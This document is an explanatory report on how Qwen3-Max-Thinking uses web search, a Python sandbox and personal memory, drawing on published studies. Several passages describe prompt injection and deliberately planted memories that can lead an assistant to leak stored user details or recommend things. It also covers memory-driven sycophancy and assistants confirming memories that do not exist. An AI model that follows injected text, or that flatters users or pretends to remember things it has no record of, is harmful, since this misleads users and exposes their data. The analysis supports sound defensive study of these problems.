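Many failures begin with the query. A model that already has a guess tends to search for it, and if the guess is wrong, the results are about the wrong thing. *LiveBrowseComp* studies this habit in recent models from other Chinese companies. It uses a version of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents, where the documents that support each answer are known, and traces the key information in each query to where it first appeared. In every model tested, the key information in more than half of the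 queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had retrieved, and this share grew as the search went on.

The models also often overlooked good results. When a search returned a document that supported the right answer, they used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

The researchers then removed all the supporting documents but left the search tool running. With no tools, six models had solved an average of 26.1% of the questions, again counting any success in four attempts. With search but no supporting documents, the average fell to 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5 dropped from 44.5% to 8.0%. *LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a sign that the models use search mainly to confirm what they already believe, and that fruitless searching leads them away from correct answers.

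That is plausible, but the fall may partly reflect caution. A model that searches, finds no support and declines to answer scores zero, just like one that answers wrongly, though many users would prefer the first. The results without tools are a bigger problem for BrowseComp, because they show that some models can answer a large share of its questions from memory. The researchers therefore wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the preceding 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%, and scores with search were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. These results don't measure Qwen3-Max-Thinking directly, but they suggest that its score of 53.9 may overstate how well it finds things it doesn't already know.

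Good queries can still return pages with conflicting information. Alibaba Cloud ran its share-price example several times, and the results show a harmless case. One answer gives the latest US price as $159.84 and another gives $160.40, with nearly the same list of sources. Both figures fall within the day's trading range, and the price may have moved between runs. But the model doesn't attribute either figure to a page, so a reader can't tell why they differ.

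Search results can also repeat a source. In the results for a different Alibaba Cloud example, which uses an older model, the same Jefferies commentary about Alibaba appears under two web addresses. A model that counts the pages that support a claim could mistake one source for two.

Unreliable pages can do real damage when the question is about health. *SafeSearch* (2025) reports that low-quality sites turn up regularly in search results, even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. The researchers compared answers with and without search on obscure questions that have no settled answer. With search, the answers often became more accepting of risky or unproven treatments, because the agent had read anecdotes and poor-quality pages. Search can therefore make an answer worse than one from the model's memory alone. The researchers also tested 17 models on 300 cases with simulated unreliable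 results, but this was before Alibaba released Qwen3-Max-Thinking in January. The closest available measurement for that model is Seal-0, where it answers fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Some pages are deliberately misleading. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) inserted manipulated content into real search results for 44 queries about health, finance, law and consumer technology, then checked whether agents recommended the product or service that the content promoted. Even the most resistant models had weaknesses, which differed from model to model.

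A page can also contain instructions aimed at the model, a technique known as prompt injection. The model reads tool results in the same text as the user's request, so it may follow a sentence on a web page as an instruction instead of treating it as information. The web extractor might filter out some of these instructions when it condenses a page, but if a language model writes the summary, that model could itself follow them. The possible harm grows with the other tools available. Injected instructions might lead a model that can only search to give a bad recommendation, but they could also lead a model with access to a user's stored details to reveal them.

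## The code interpreter

The code interpreter lets Qwen3-Max-Thinking run Python programs in a sandbox and read the output, instead of working out calculations in its own text.

Alibaba Cloud documents the interface in far more detail than the sandbox, but its examples give some clues. One program is just `123**21`. An ordinary Python script with only that line would print nothing, so the sandbox evidently returns the value of the last line, as an interactive Python session does. It is less clear whether variables survive from one run to the next. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a sandbox in which they do, which lets a model build on earlier calculations. Alibaba's sandbox may work this way too, since runs in the same session share an identifier.

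### Why running code helps

A model that multiplies two long numbers in text has to predict every digit and every carry correctly, and one wrong digit makes the result wrong. If each step had an independent 99.9% chance of being right, a 1,000-step calculation would be correct only about 37% of the time. Python's integer arithmetic is exact for any numbers that fit in memory, so a model using the code interpreter only has to write the expression correctly.

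Code also makes it practical to try every case. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give an example from a small Qwen3 model that they trained to use Python. The problem concerns polygons with m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b, whose corners all lie on a circle of radius a + b. It asks how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, allow such a polygon. The model first used geometry to reduce the problem to an equation, in which x stands for a/(a + b):

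m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

It then wrote a loop that tested all 10,000 pairs for a solution and counted 940. Unlike the geometry, this step required no insight, only far more repeated checks than a model could work through in words.

Data analysis has a similar division of labour. Across eleven models, *E-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on multi-step tasks in product settings, found that code execution helped most with collecting complete data, filtering it by several conditions, and computing totals. It helped less when the model had to choose the right items or decide exactly where to draw a boundary. In the launch-day request about memory-chip stocks, Python could draw the price charts reliably, but the model still had to decide which companies to include.

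A model can also run code to check an answer it has already reached. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes this habit in Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a smaller model from the same family, which used Python to confirm its own reasoning rather than to solve the problem. In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) found that stronger models more often checked intermediate results and revised failed attempts when they worked with code.

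### The formal argument

Lin and Xu set out to prove that a tool lets a model reach solutions that it could not reach in words. Their first theorem compares two copies of the same model, one with a tool and one without. Suppose that a correct solution contains the output of a function that behaves randomly, so that nobody can predict its value without running it. The copy with the tool runs the function and reads the value, while the other copy has to guess. If the value is k bits long, then

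P(solution without the tool) = P(solution with the tool) × 2^(−k).

For k = 256, a common length in cryptography, the last factor is about 10^(−77), so in practice the copy without the tool will never produce the solution, though it is theoretically possible.

This theorem has little bearing on ordinary mathematics, which isn't random. A model without tools can work out 123 to the power of 21 step by step if it has enough tokens. Lin and Xu's second theorem therefore counts every token in a solution, including the tool's output, and a strategy is feasible if the model can carry it out within a fixed budget. Checking every number up to N in words takes a number of tokens proportional to N, while a loop takes a few dozen tokens almost regardless of N. For any budget, the strategy is therefore feasible only with the tool beyond some problem size.

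If Qwen3-Max-Thinking used ten tokens to check each number, it would run out of its 81,920 reasoning tokens after 8,192 numbers. Writing a loop to check ten million numbers in the code interpreter would take very few of those tokens.

The second theorem is convincing, but it is about strategies rather than answers. A model can't add the numbers from 1 to ten million one at a time in words, but it can get the total from the formula N(N + 1)/2. The theorem also assumes that the program finishes, but some searches are too large for any computer.

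The proof also assumes that a model with a tool can do everything the text-only model can, because it can always ignore the tool. A real model may use the tool when it shouldn't. Lin and Xu gave two models, one with Python and one text-only, 256 attempts at each of 512 hard problems. Of the 512 problems, 15.4% were solved only by the model with Python and 1.8% only by the text-only model.

*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether code helps mainly as a notation, because writing a program forces a model to be precise. Across six models and 1,113 algorithmic problems, 17.21% of answers were right when the models reasoned in words, 17.37% when they wrote programs and simulated running them, and 48.84% when Python ran the same programs.

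Writing code without running it therefore achieved almost nothing. Python also rarely did worse than the model's own simulation. Only Python gave the right answer in 33.08% of cases, and only the simulation did in 1.61%. The main experiment used mostly small or older models, and every problem had an answer that a program could compute, so the gap would probably be smaller for a strong model on everyday questions.

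### Gains with the interpreter on and off

Alibaba has published no score that isolates the interpreter's effect on Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Humanity's Last Exam score with tools reflects both the interpreter and search. On competition mathematics, the interpreter may have little room to improve results. Alibaba Cloud lists scores of 98.0 and 94.7 on two rounds of the HMMT competition, and 83.9 on IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad-style problems. These scores are presumably without tools, since the table labels only Humanity's Last Exam as a test with tools.

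For Qwen3.5, Qwen does report scores with and without the interpreter on two image tests. With it, the score on BabyVision, which tests basic visual skills, rises from 43.3 to 52.3, passing Gemini 3 Pro's 49.7. The score on V*, which asks about small details in large images, rises from 91.1 to 95.8, eliminating more than half of the errors. Python can crop, enlarge and measure images, which probably explains the gains. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reads only text, so it can't benefit this way.

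Research on other models shows how large the effect can be when a task is mostly computation. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) uses puzzles built around a hidden formula whose output is 0 or 1. Each term of the formula flips the output when certain inputs are all 1. The model is given the first terms and 32 examples of inputs and outputs, and has to find the next term. It must first compute and cancel the effect of the known terms on each example. Adding terms increases the amount of computation but doesn't change the reasoning.

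With 15 known terms and no tools, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 solved all ten puzzles and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 solved six. With 127 terms, each solved 3 of 100. When they could run code, Sol solved 50 of 50 and Opus 49 of 50. To separate running code from knowing which code to write, Koplow and colleagues also tested two small Qwen3 thinking models. After a model had solved a puzzle with Python, they switched execution off and gave it the next puzzle, with the successful program and its output still in the context. Both models got less than 1% right, even with three chances to revise their answers.

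These puzzles were designed to need a lot of exact computation, which is where an interpreter helps most. On competition mathematics, Lin and Xu measured a smaller but still substantial difference. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

| | Text only, 1 attempt | With Python, 1 attempt | Text only, 256 attempts | With Python, 256 attempts |
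|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 78.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Omni-MATH, 512 hard problems | 35.9 | 51.3 | 68.4 | 82.0 |

The comparison isn't entirely fair. The text-only model is the standard Qwen3-8B, while the model with Python had extra reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems, so some of the gain may come from that training. Lin and Xu also capped responses at 16,384 tokens, a fifth of what Qwen3-Max-Thinking can use for reasoning alone. This limit puts the text-only model at a disadvantage because it has to write everything out.

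Lin and Xu had another model rate how much each Omni-MATH problem depended on computation. Even on the most abstract problems, the model with Python led by about nine percentage points after 256 attempts. The extra training could also explain part of this lead, as could experimenting with examples, which helps even when no program can solve the problem outright.

A code interpreter helps little with some kinds of problem. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) compared four types of mathematics problem and found minimal improvement in geometry. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) tested whether code makes a model more robust to changes in the names or numbers in grade-school problems. Across 1,000 problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 was most robust when it reasoned in words. Its accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, although the differences between methods were not statistically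 significant. The arithmetic in such problems is easy, so the model gains little from doing it in Python.

### Where exactness ends

Python correctly calculated both large powers in Alibaba Cloud's examples. The first, 123 to the power of 21, is 77269364466549865653073473388030061522211723. It has 44 digits, not the 43 stated in one of the sample answers.

The model presumably counted the digits itself. Counting dozens of digits is a repetitive task that Python does better, and `len(str(123**21))` would have returned 44. The model may also have estimated the length with a logarithm, since 21 × log₁₀(123) is about 43.89, which has to be rounded up to give the number of digits. This sample is timestamped 31 October 2025 and comes from an earlier version of Qwen3-Max, as do the token counts for the same calculation.

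In the second example, the model divided 123 to the power of 23 by 5 with Python's `/` operator, which gives a floating-point number, a format that keeps only about 16 significant digits. The output was 2.338016430028866e+47, which means 2.338016430028866 × 10^47. The exact quotient is

233801643002886583493069715777501360153908231453.4

The output differs from this by about 1.65 × 10^31, which is less than one part in 10^16 of the quotient. Most users would never need more precision than that, but someone checking a problem in number theory might need every digit. `divmod(123**23, 5)` would have provided them by returning the whole part of the quotient and a remainder of 2.

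The sandbox executed the program correctly in both cases. In the division example, the model used an operator that rounds, then put "=" before the rounded number without saying it was approximate. The mistake about 43 digits appeared only in the text around a correct result. Rerunning the code would therefore not have exposed either problem. A reader has to check whether the program answers the question and whether the model describes the output accurately.

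### When code replaces reasoning

A program can also produce a correct result that doesn't justify the conclusion drawn from it. If a program tests the first million whole numbers and finds no exception to a rule, the rule may still fail for a larger number. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, call this kind of overreliance on code "tool-induced myopia".

The researchers collected 1,679 competition problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient, and tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 1,000 of them, with and without a code interpreter. To compare the reasoning, they looked only at solutions with correct final answers. GPT-5 compared each model's solutions with and without the interpreter, and counted how many steps of a reference solution each one left out. A separate model, trained to grade mathematical reasoning, scored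 the individual steps.

| Average of seven models | Without interpreter | With interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Reference steps left out | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Solutions that GPT-5 preferred | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Score for individual steps | 76.7 | 71.1 |

The models got more answers right with the interpreter, but their reasoning was somewhat worse on all three measures. Arithmetic mistakes became rarer, while faulty logic, unsupported assumptions and unsuitable strategies became more common.

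Individual models varied widely around these averages. GPT-5 preferred GPT-4.1-mini's solutions without the interpreter by 58.6% to 41.4%, but it preferred Claude Opus 4's solutions with the interpreter by almost the same margin. It also slightly preferred o4-mini's solutions with the interpreter, and that model's accuracy rose from 45.1% to 64.4%. Reasoning therefore tended to decline with the interpreter, but not in every model.

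Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also found that reasoning generally got worse as the number of tool calls rose. Heavy use of code may crowd out reasoning, but harder problems probably lead to both more calls and weaker arguments. The researchers ruled out the length and complexity of the code as an explanation, since neither correlated significantly with the number of missing steps.

They then read 70 solutions themselves and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. This figure is a poor estimate of how common the problem is, because they had picked the ten most suspicious solutions from each model. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. It found one set by algebra and then wrote a program to search for others. The program found three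 sets in total, starting at 1, 2 and 6, and the model concluded that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

The answer is correct, and the model came close to proving it. It left out a short step showing that only finitely many cases need to be checked, which the code interpreter could do. If the smallest number is n, two of the products always add up to at least 2n² + 6n + 2, while the third is at most n² + 9n + 20. The first expression is larger from n = 7 onwards, so there are no solutions in that range, and checking n = 1 to 6 by program would have completed the proof.

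The polygon count has a similar gap. The program looked for a sign change between two points in each half of the range, which can miss solutions when a curve crosses zero twice. That doesn't happen in this problem, and 940 is correct, but the model accepted the number as soon as it appeared.

This doesn't matter to a user who needs only the number 940, but one who needs a guarantee that covers every case could mistake a search for a proof. Nobody appears to have run this test on Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It may well have the same weakness, since the reasoning models in the study called the interpreter much more often than the other models did.

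Fatahi Bayat and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. GPT-5 rated the resulting solutions better than the original ones with the interpreter in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. They got better results by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on pairs of solutions that had the same answer, one well reasoned and the other too dependent on code. GPT-5 rated the fine-tuned model's solutions better in 58.2% of comparisons, and accuracy rose slightly to 27.6%, although the score for individual steps fell from 85.9 to 83.3.

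*Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) proposes almost the opposite. Its models write one short plan in words and then do all further reasoning in code, so the interpreter produces every intermediate value. This should prevent slips like the miscounted digits, but it would not have supplied the missing step in the six-integer problem, because running a program does not show that it covers every case.

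## Personalized memory

The memory tool in Qwen Chat gives Qwen3-Max-Thinking access to facts about the user from earlier conversations. Someone who has asked the assistant to remember a nut allergy shouldn't have to mention it again when asking for a recipe a month later.

### Three things called memory

In a chat application, "memory" can mean the current conversation, the knowledge in the model's weights, or a store of facts about one person. The current conversation doesn't carry over to a new chat. The knowledge in the weights comes from training and is the same for every user. The memory tool draws on that store of personal facts, which software keeps outside the model and carries from chat to chat. The model can use a stored fact only after software has copied it into the context window.

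Even the current conversation may be an incomplete record, because standard chat interfaces discard a model's reasoning between turns, as Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. A model hosting a game of Hangman may pick a secret word in its reasoning and no longer have it when the first guess arrives. The researchers documented this in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Memory systems that store and retrieve facts from the dialogue also failed their tests, since the secret word never appears in the dialogue.

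### What Alibaba has said about Qwen Chat

The Qwen team announced Chat Memory on 16 October 2025. According to Pandaily's *Qwen Launches “Chat Memory,” Adding Long-term Personalization to its AI Assistant* (2025), users choose which details to store, and the assistant recalls them in later conversations. The team presented this as explicit memory under the user's control. The report doesn't mention a way to view, correct or delete saved details.

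Since January, the model itself has selected the memory tool. Alibaba has not published how the tool works inside Qwen3-Max-Thinking, including how it searches stored facts and whether the model can save new facts or only read existing ones. If the model can save facts, it is unclear whether the user still has to approve each one.

### A documented design: the long-term memory API

Model Studio has no built-in memory tool for this model, but Alibaba sells developers a separate memory service. This service is the best available example of how Alibaba builds a memory system, although no source shows that Qwen Chat uses it. The service extracts facts from conversations automatically, whereas Qwen Chat, as announced, saved what users chose to save.

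Alibaba Cloud's *Long-term memory API* includes an example that runs through four steps:

1. Extraction: a user writes "Remind me to drink water at 9 AM every day." The developer's program sends this exchange to the service, which condenses it into a short statement. Alibaba Cloud's *Core Concepts* gives a stored fact of this kind as "User needs hydration reminder at 9 AM daily".
2. Storage: the service files the statement under an identifier for that user, here `user_001`.
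3. Search: in a later conversation the user asks, "What do I need to do?" The program sends the question and the identifier to the service, which returns the stored facts closest in meaning.
4. Insertion: the program adds these facts to the prompt, and the model can answer that the user wants to drink water at nine.

The question and the stored fact have almost no words in common, so a keyword search would probably miss the match. Searches by meaning usually rely on embeddings, long lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of the similarity between a question q and a stored fact m is

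similarity(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| × |m|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Alibaba doesn't publish its own formula. Its service does use a threshold between 0 and 1 to filter out weak matches, and Alibaba recommends setting it between 0.5 and 0.7.

The right threshold is hard to choose. For a question as vague as "What do I need to do?", a strict threshold might exclude the reminder, while a loose one might let in the user's love of football. AgentScope, a toolkit from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, uses a much looser default of 0.3 in *Bailian Memory*, its guide to connecting this service to an agent. Developers can also have a language model judge whether each match is relevant, but this takes longer and costs more.

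Alibaba Cloud's *Quickstart* adds a second request to the example, for a reminder to organize meeting notes at 10 AM tomorrow. The same search should find both requests. Two days later, the reminder's time has passed, but it is still in the store. Unless the service replaced "tomorrow" with a date, the model can't tell from the text that the reminder is out of date. Alibaba Cloud's *Frequently asked questions about memory* lists a preset expiry of 180 days for the default store, so searches could keep returning the reminder for that long.

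The service also stores requests for reminders, but other software would have to send the message at nine o'clock. In the example, the user hears about the water only after asking.

### When the model decides to look

Developers can add stored facts to every prompt or let the model request them. AgentScope's *Long-Term Memory* documents both approaches. In "static_control" mode, software searches the store before each reply and inserts up to five matches by default. In "agent_control" mode, the model searches memory with one tool and adds to it with another, and the store is searched or updated only when the model calls them. AgentScope uses both modes by default. Alibaba's description of Qwen3-Max-Thinking fits "agent_control", though Qwen Chat could also be inserting some facts automatically.

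Letting the model decide when to search memory also lets it write a better query. Instead of searching for "What do I need to do?", it could search for "reminders" and "daily tasks". AgentScope's search tool accepts several keywords, searches for each one separately and merges the results. The model can also skip the search when a question has nothing to do with the user. However, each time it searches memory, it needs an extra pass through the calling loop.

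The main disadvantage is that the model can miss relevant memories because it searches only when a request appears to need them. Suppose the user with the nut allergy asks for a quick dinner idea. An automatic search has a reasonable chance of finding the allergy, but a model that treats the question as self-contained will answer without searching, and nothing in the conversation will show that it missed anything.

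AgentScope's own file-based memory offers a compromise. It always puts a short index of the stored files in the prompt, so the model can see that a file on diet exists and open it if necessary. A second process picks out relevant files in the background, but they arrive too late if the model answers first. Baldelli and colleagues describe the general trade-off similarly, saying that fixed procedures are more predictable, while letting the model decide adds flexibility, variability and new ways to fail.

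There is some evidence that selective access helps, although it comes from agents that remember earlier tasks rather than facts about users. In *Memory as a Controlled Process*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to decide when an agent should retrieve memories and how many. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the agent using GPT-4.1-mini scored 69.5% without memory, 66.5% with a system that retrieved memories in a fixed way, and 71.5% when the program controlled that system.

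This is weak evidence that constant retrieval does harm. Two other fixed systems also scored 71.5%, and the fixed system that had lowered the score raised it from 67.5% to 69.0% in a different agent framework. The evidence that the program uses fewer input tokens is clearer. Across six benchmarks, it reduced the average number by 10.9% to 24.1% compared with the fixed system.

### Wrong and outdated facts

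An assistant with memory can give a wrong answer because its memory never received a fact, received a false one, or kept an outdated one. LongMemEval, a 2025 benchmark, has 500 questions about chat histories that span about two and a half years and include facts that change. It grades only the final answer, so its scores don't distinguish between these causes.

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) checks each stage separately. The researchers invented 20 users with personalities, careers and changing tastes, and generated about 30,000 rounds of dialogue between these users and an assistant. For each session, they listed the facts that a memory system should save or change. Human reviewers checked 700 sessions and rated 95.7% of the material correct. The researchers also planted false details that the assistant mentions in passing and the user never confirms. GPT-4o answered 3,467 questions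 using the memories that each system retrieved.

| | Mem0 | Memobase | MemOS | Supermemory | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected facts saved | 42.9% | 14.6% | 74.1% | 41.5% | not measured |
| Accuracy of everything saved | 60.9% | 32.3% | 59.6% | 60.8% | not measured |
| Planted false details ignored | 56.8% | 80.8% | 44.9% | 51.8% | not measured |
| Changed facts updated correctly | 25.5% | 5.2% | 62.1% | 16.4% | 47.3% |
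| Changed facts not updated | 74.0% | 94.3% | 37.5% | 82.5% | 52.3% |
| Questions answered correctly | 53.0% | 35.3% | 67.2% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Questions answered wrongly | 19.2% | 30.0% | 15.2% | 22.2% | 21.9% |
| Questions unanswered for lack of a memory | 27.8% | 34.7% | 17.6% | 23.7% | 22.6% |

MemOS does best overall, but one of the organisations behind the benchmark, MemTensor, makes MemOS. None of the systems comes from Alibaba.

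Extraction can fail when a user changes their mind or corrects the assistant. In one example, a user says that a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider their earlier dislike, but the system saves "Dislikes parrots". In another, the assistant recalls a friend's name as Mark and the user corrects it to Joseph, but the system saves Mark.

Systems that saved more of the expected facts also tended to save more of the false ones. Memobase ignored 81% of the planted false details but missed 85% of the facts it should have saved. When Chen and colleagues padded each user's history with irrelevant dialogue to about a million tokens, the share of false details Mem0 ignored rose to 87.7%, while the share of expected facts it saved fell to 3.2%. MemOS, by contrast, saved 81.9% of the expected facts but ignored only 28.9% of the false details.

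The systems rarely wrote a wrong update, but they missed between 37% and 94% of the changes. Chen and colleagues attribute this largely to extraction, because a system can't revise a fact that it never saved. If a system saved the old fact but missed the change, the model retrieves the outdated version. For example, one user's health improves to "Good" and then worsens to "Poor", but the system still has "Good".

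Alibaba Cloud's *Long-term memory*, which describes the predecessor of the current service, gives an example of a user's preference changing as the system processes it. A user says that Sichuan cuisine is too spicy, and the system saves this as "User does not like spicy food, especially Sichuan cuisine". A summary field then turns it into "does not eat spicy food". The user might enjoy a mild curry, but an assistant that relies on the summary might not suggest one. Alibaba also warns that a passing remark about trying vegetarian food can affect what the system remembers.

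The way a fact is stored affects how long it stays accurate, as with a user's age. The older service converts "I am 20 years old" into a birth year. This can be off by one, because a 20-year-old may have been born in either of two calendar years, but the error doesn't grow. For the current service, Alibaba gives "Age 28" as an example of a fixed attribute in a user profile, though the age will be wrong within a year.

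Memories can become outdated even if users approve each one. OpenAI's original memory feature for ChatGPT, from April 2024, relied mainly on explicit requests, such as asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI now says that these saved memories tended to become stale and eventually incorrect or irrelevant. It has since added a process that organises memories in the background using past chats. Qwen Code, Qwen's programming assistant, similarly reorganises its memories periodically and removes stale ones. Alibaba hasn't said whether Qwen Chat does this.

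### When accurate memories distort answers

A stored fact can make an answer worse even when it is true. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which a model answers a factual question correctly without the user's history but wrongly with it. Alibaba, by contrast, credits memory with reducing hallucination.

Their benchmark combines user histories from LongMemEval with questions from two other collections that can only be answered by linking several facts. Of its 1,000 questions across 500 users, half depend on the user's history and half are factual questions with the same answer for everyone. The researchers tested four ways of supplying the history to three small models, two of them older Qwen models. Accuracy on the factual questions ranged from 8.8% to 40.4% and fell as they included more of the history.

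The researchers built the benchmark to expose the problem, so these error rates don't represent everyday use. But the models evidently could have answered most of the questions. Sun and colleagues added a detector that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether the history is interfering with a factual answer, and cancels the history's effect if it is. In the worst case, an 8B-parameter Llama model, accuracy rose from 8.8% to 80.4% on factual questions and barely changed on personal questions, from 35.6% to 34.8%.

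The detector needs access to a model's internals, so only Alibaba could apply it to Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Letting the model decide when to consult memory might be a simpler way to get part of the same effect, since the user's history can't mislead the model on a factual question if the model doesn't look it up. This works only if the model recognises factual questions. Nobody has published a test of this in Qwen Chat.

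Sun and colleagues also simulated what happens when people learn from a personalized assistant. Small language models played the learners and asked larger ones about 100 questions that they couldn't answer themselves. Learners with a personalized teacher were 10.5% less accurate on average than those with an ordinary one. Human learners might be more sceptical, or might put even more trust in an assistant that knows them.

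Memory can also make models more sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes agreeing with users too readily from adopting their point of view. Profiles built from a user's past conversations were associated with more excessive agreement, though Llama 4 Scout showed no increase with profiles, possibly because it was poor at writing them, and user context had no such effect on GPT 5.1. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) summarises the results as showing that whether a model adopts a user's point of view depends on whether it can work out what the user thinks. A richer store of personal facts would make that easier.

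*OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants with memory confirm memories that don't exist, a type of flattery specific to such assistants. To take an invented example, if a user asks about a holiday in Lisbon that they never mentioned, the assistant should reply that it has no record of one. If it plays along, it misleads the user about what it has stored, and a system that extracts facts from conversations might then save the holiday as real.

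### Privacy and planted memories

Qwen Cloud says it doesn't keep the inputs and outputs of an ordinary API request in permanent storage after returning the response, although the Responses API does store conversations. A memory service has to keep personal information to be useful, and Alibaba's keeps facts indefinitely unless the developer sets an expiry date or uses a rule that has one.

Alibaba says the older version of the service saved only extracted facts, not the original conversations. This limits what a leak could reveal, but a user who disputes a stored fact has no record to check it against.

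Developers can view, search, correct and delete memories, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Manage memories*. Their users can do so only if the developer provides a way. Deletion can be confusing even when an application has controls for it. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI, deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories saved from it, so a user has to delete both. In *Understanding Users’ Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM’s RAG-based Memory* (2025), interviews with 18 people revealed varied and often incomplete ideas of how chatbot memory works, and concerns about privacy, control and accuracy.

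Keeping users' memories separate also depends partly on the developer. The current service separates memories by the user identifier in each request, so a program that sends the wrong identifier could retrieve another user's facts. The older service had a riskier default because, if a developer didn't specify a memory store, it used the one attached to the application, which could mix facts from all of the application's users.

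An attacker can also plant a false memory deliberately. Text in a web page or shared document might lead an assistant to save a made-up preference or a false fact about the user. Ordinary prompt injection affects the conversation in which the model reads the malicious text, but a planted memory can influence conversations weeks later, when the user has no reason to connect a strange recommendation with the text that caused it.

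The HaluMem results suggest that automatic extraction offers limited protection. In the standard test, the systems saved between 19% and 55% of the unconfirmed false details, even though these were not deliberate attacks. AgentScope's connector to Alibaba's service reduces the risk by saving only what the user and the assistant write, leaving out tool results. But a false statement from a web page can still be saved if the assistant repeats it in its answer. Asking the user to approve each memory, as Qwen Chat did at launch, is a stronger safeguard, provided that the user reads the exact text before agreeing.

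## How the model was trained to use tools

Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max-Thinking to use tools in two stages, first with fine-tuning and then with feedback on a wide range of tasks. It hasn't published the detailed method. The best available evidence comes from the Qwen team's papers on related models and from outside studies that trained smaller Qwen models to search or run code, though the method used for the January 2026 model may differ from all of them.

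### Learning the format by imitation

In supervised fine-tuning for tool use, each example is a complete trajectory: a question, reasoning, a tool call, the tool's result, more reasoning and an answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make it more likely to write each next token of the example. After enough examples, the model writes calls in a format the server can recognise and tends to make them in plausible places, such as before a long multiplication.

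Even models that reason well need this stage. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* starts with two Qwen3 thinking models that are strong at long reasoning but unreliable at mixing it with tool calls. The format can also break down again later in training. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) gives an example from training small Qwen models. The model opens a tool call but writes its end-of-turn marker where the tool's name and arguments belong, so no server could run the call.

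Developers can produce the examples automatically. In *ReTool*, a ByteDance study, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) began with written solutions to mathematics problems. They had a language model replace manual calculations with Python code and its output, then threw out any solution with faulty formatting or a wrong final answer.

Such examples show where code is useful in general, but whether a call helps depends on the model making it. An example might state the melting point of an obscure compound without searching because the model that wrote it knew the figure. A model that doesn't know the figure learns from this example to state one anyway. The model also learns to search unnecessarily when an example looks up something it already knows. Training teaches the model to reproduce the examples and doesn't measure whether a call improves its answer.

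Imitation can even make a model worse at some problems. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen3 base model on 5,000 mathematics solutions, without tools. Its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from 71.6 to 65.8, although its score on the harder AIME problems rose from 7.7 to 14.8.

The Qwen team's use of imitation has varied. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team kept the first round of fine-tuning on reasoning examples as small as possible, to leave room for improvement during reinforcement learning. But in *SWE-Universe*, another Qwen paper, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 500,000 successful trajectories from a large coding model, totaling 30 billion tokens, and trained a smaller model on all of them. The smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, rose from 50.3%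 to over 61%. Imitation on this scale evidently teaches much more than format. Alibaba hasn't said how much imitation training Qwen3-Max-Thinking received.

### Scoring the model's own attempts

In the second stage, the model works on tasks with the tools switched on, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes such a stage for the largest Qwen3 models, covering more than 20 types of task, each with its own scoring criteria. For tool use, the model goes through "complete multi-turn interaction cycles with real environment execution feedback". If its code crashes, it reads the error message and has to recover, just as it would when answering a user.

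The tasks also include answering from retrieved documents, where the rewards favour accuracy to reduce hallucination. This is the closest published precedent for Alibaba's later claim about search.

The report defines three types of reward:

1. A rule-based reward depends, for example, on whether the answer is correct or the response follows the required format.
2. A model-based reward with a reference answer comes from a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which compares the response with a known good answer and scores it.
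3. A model-based reward without a reference answer comes from a separate model that the team trained on human preferences. It gives each response a single number.

Alibaba's description of the January model mentions rule-based and model-based feedback, which fits this list. But the report is from May 2025, eight months before that model, and the team has probably replaced the judging model since.

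The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (November 2025) describes a more recent precedent, in models that also read images. To teach them to use tools while reasoning, the team again fine-tuned them on examples, then used reinforcement learning with live tools. The sequence Alibaba announced in January was therefore already the team's normal practice.

### How one good search becomes a habit

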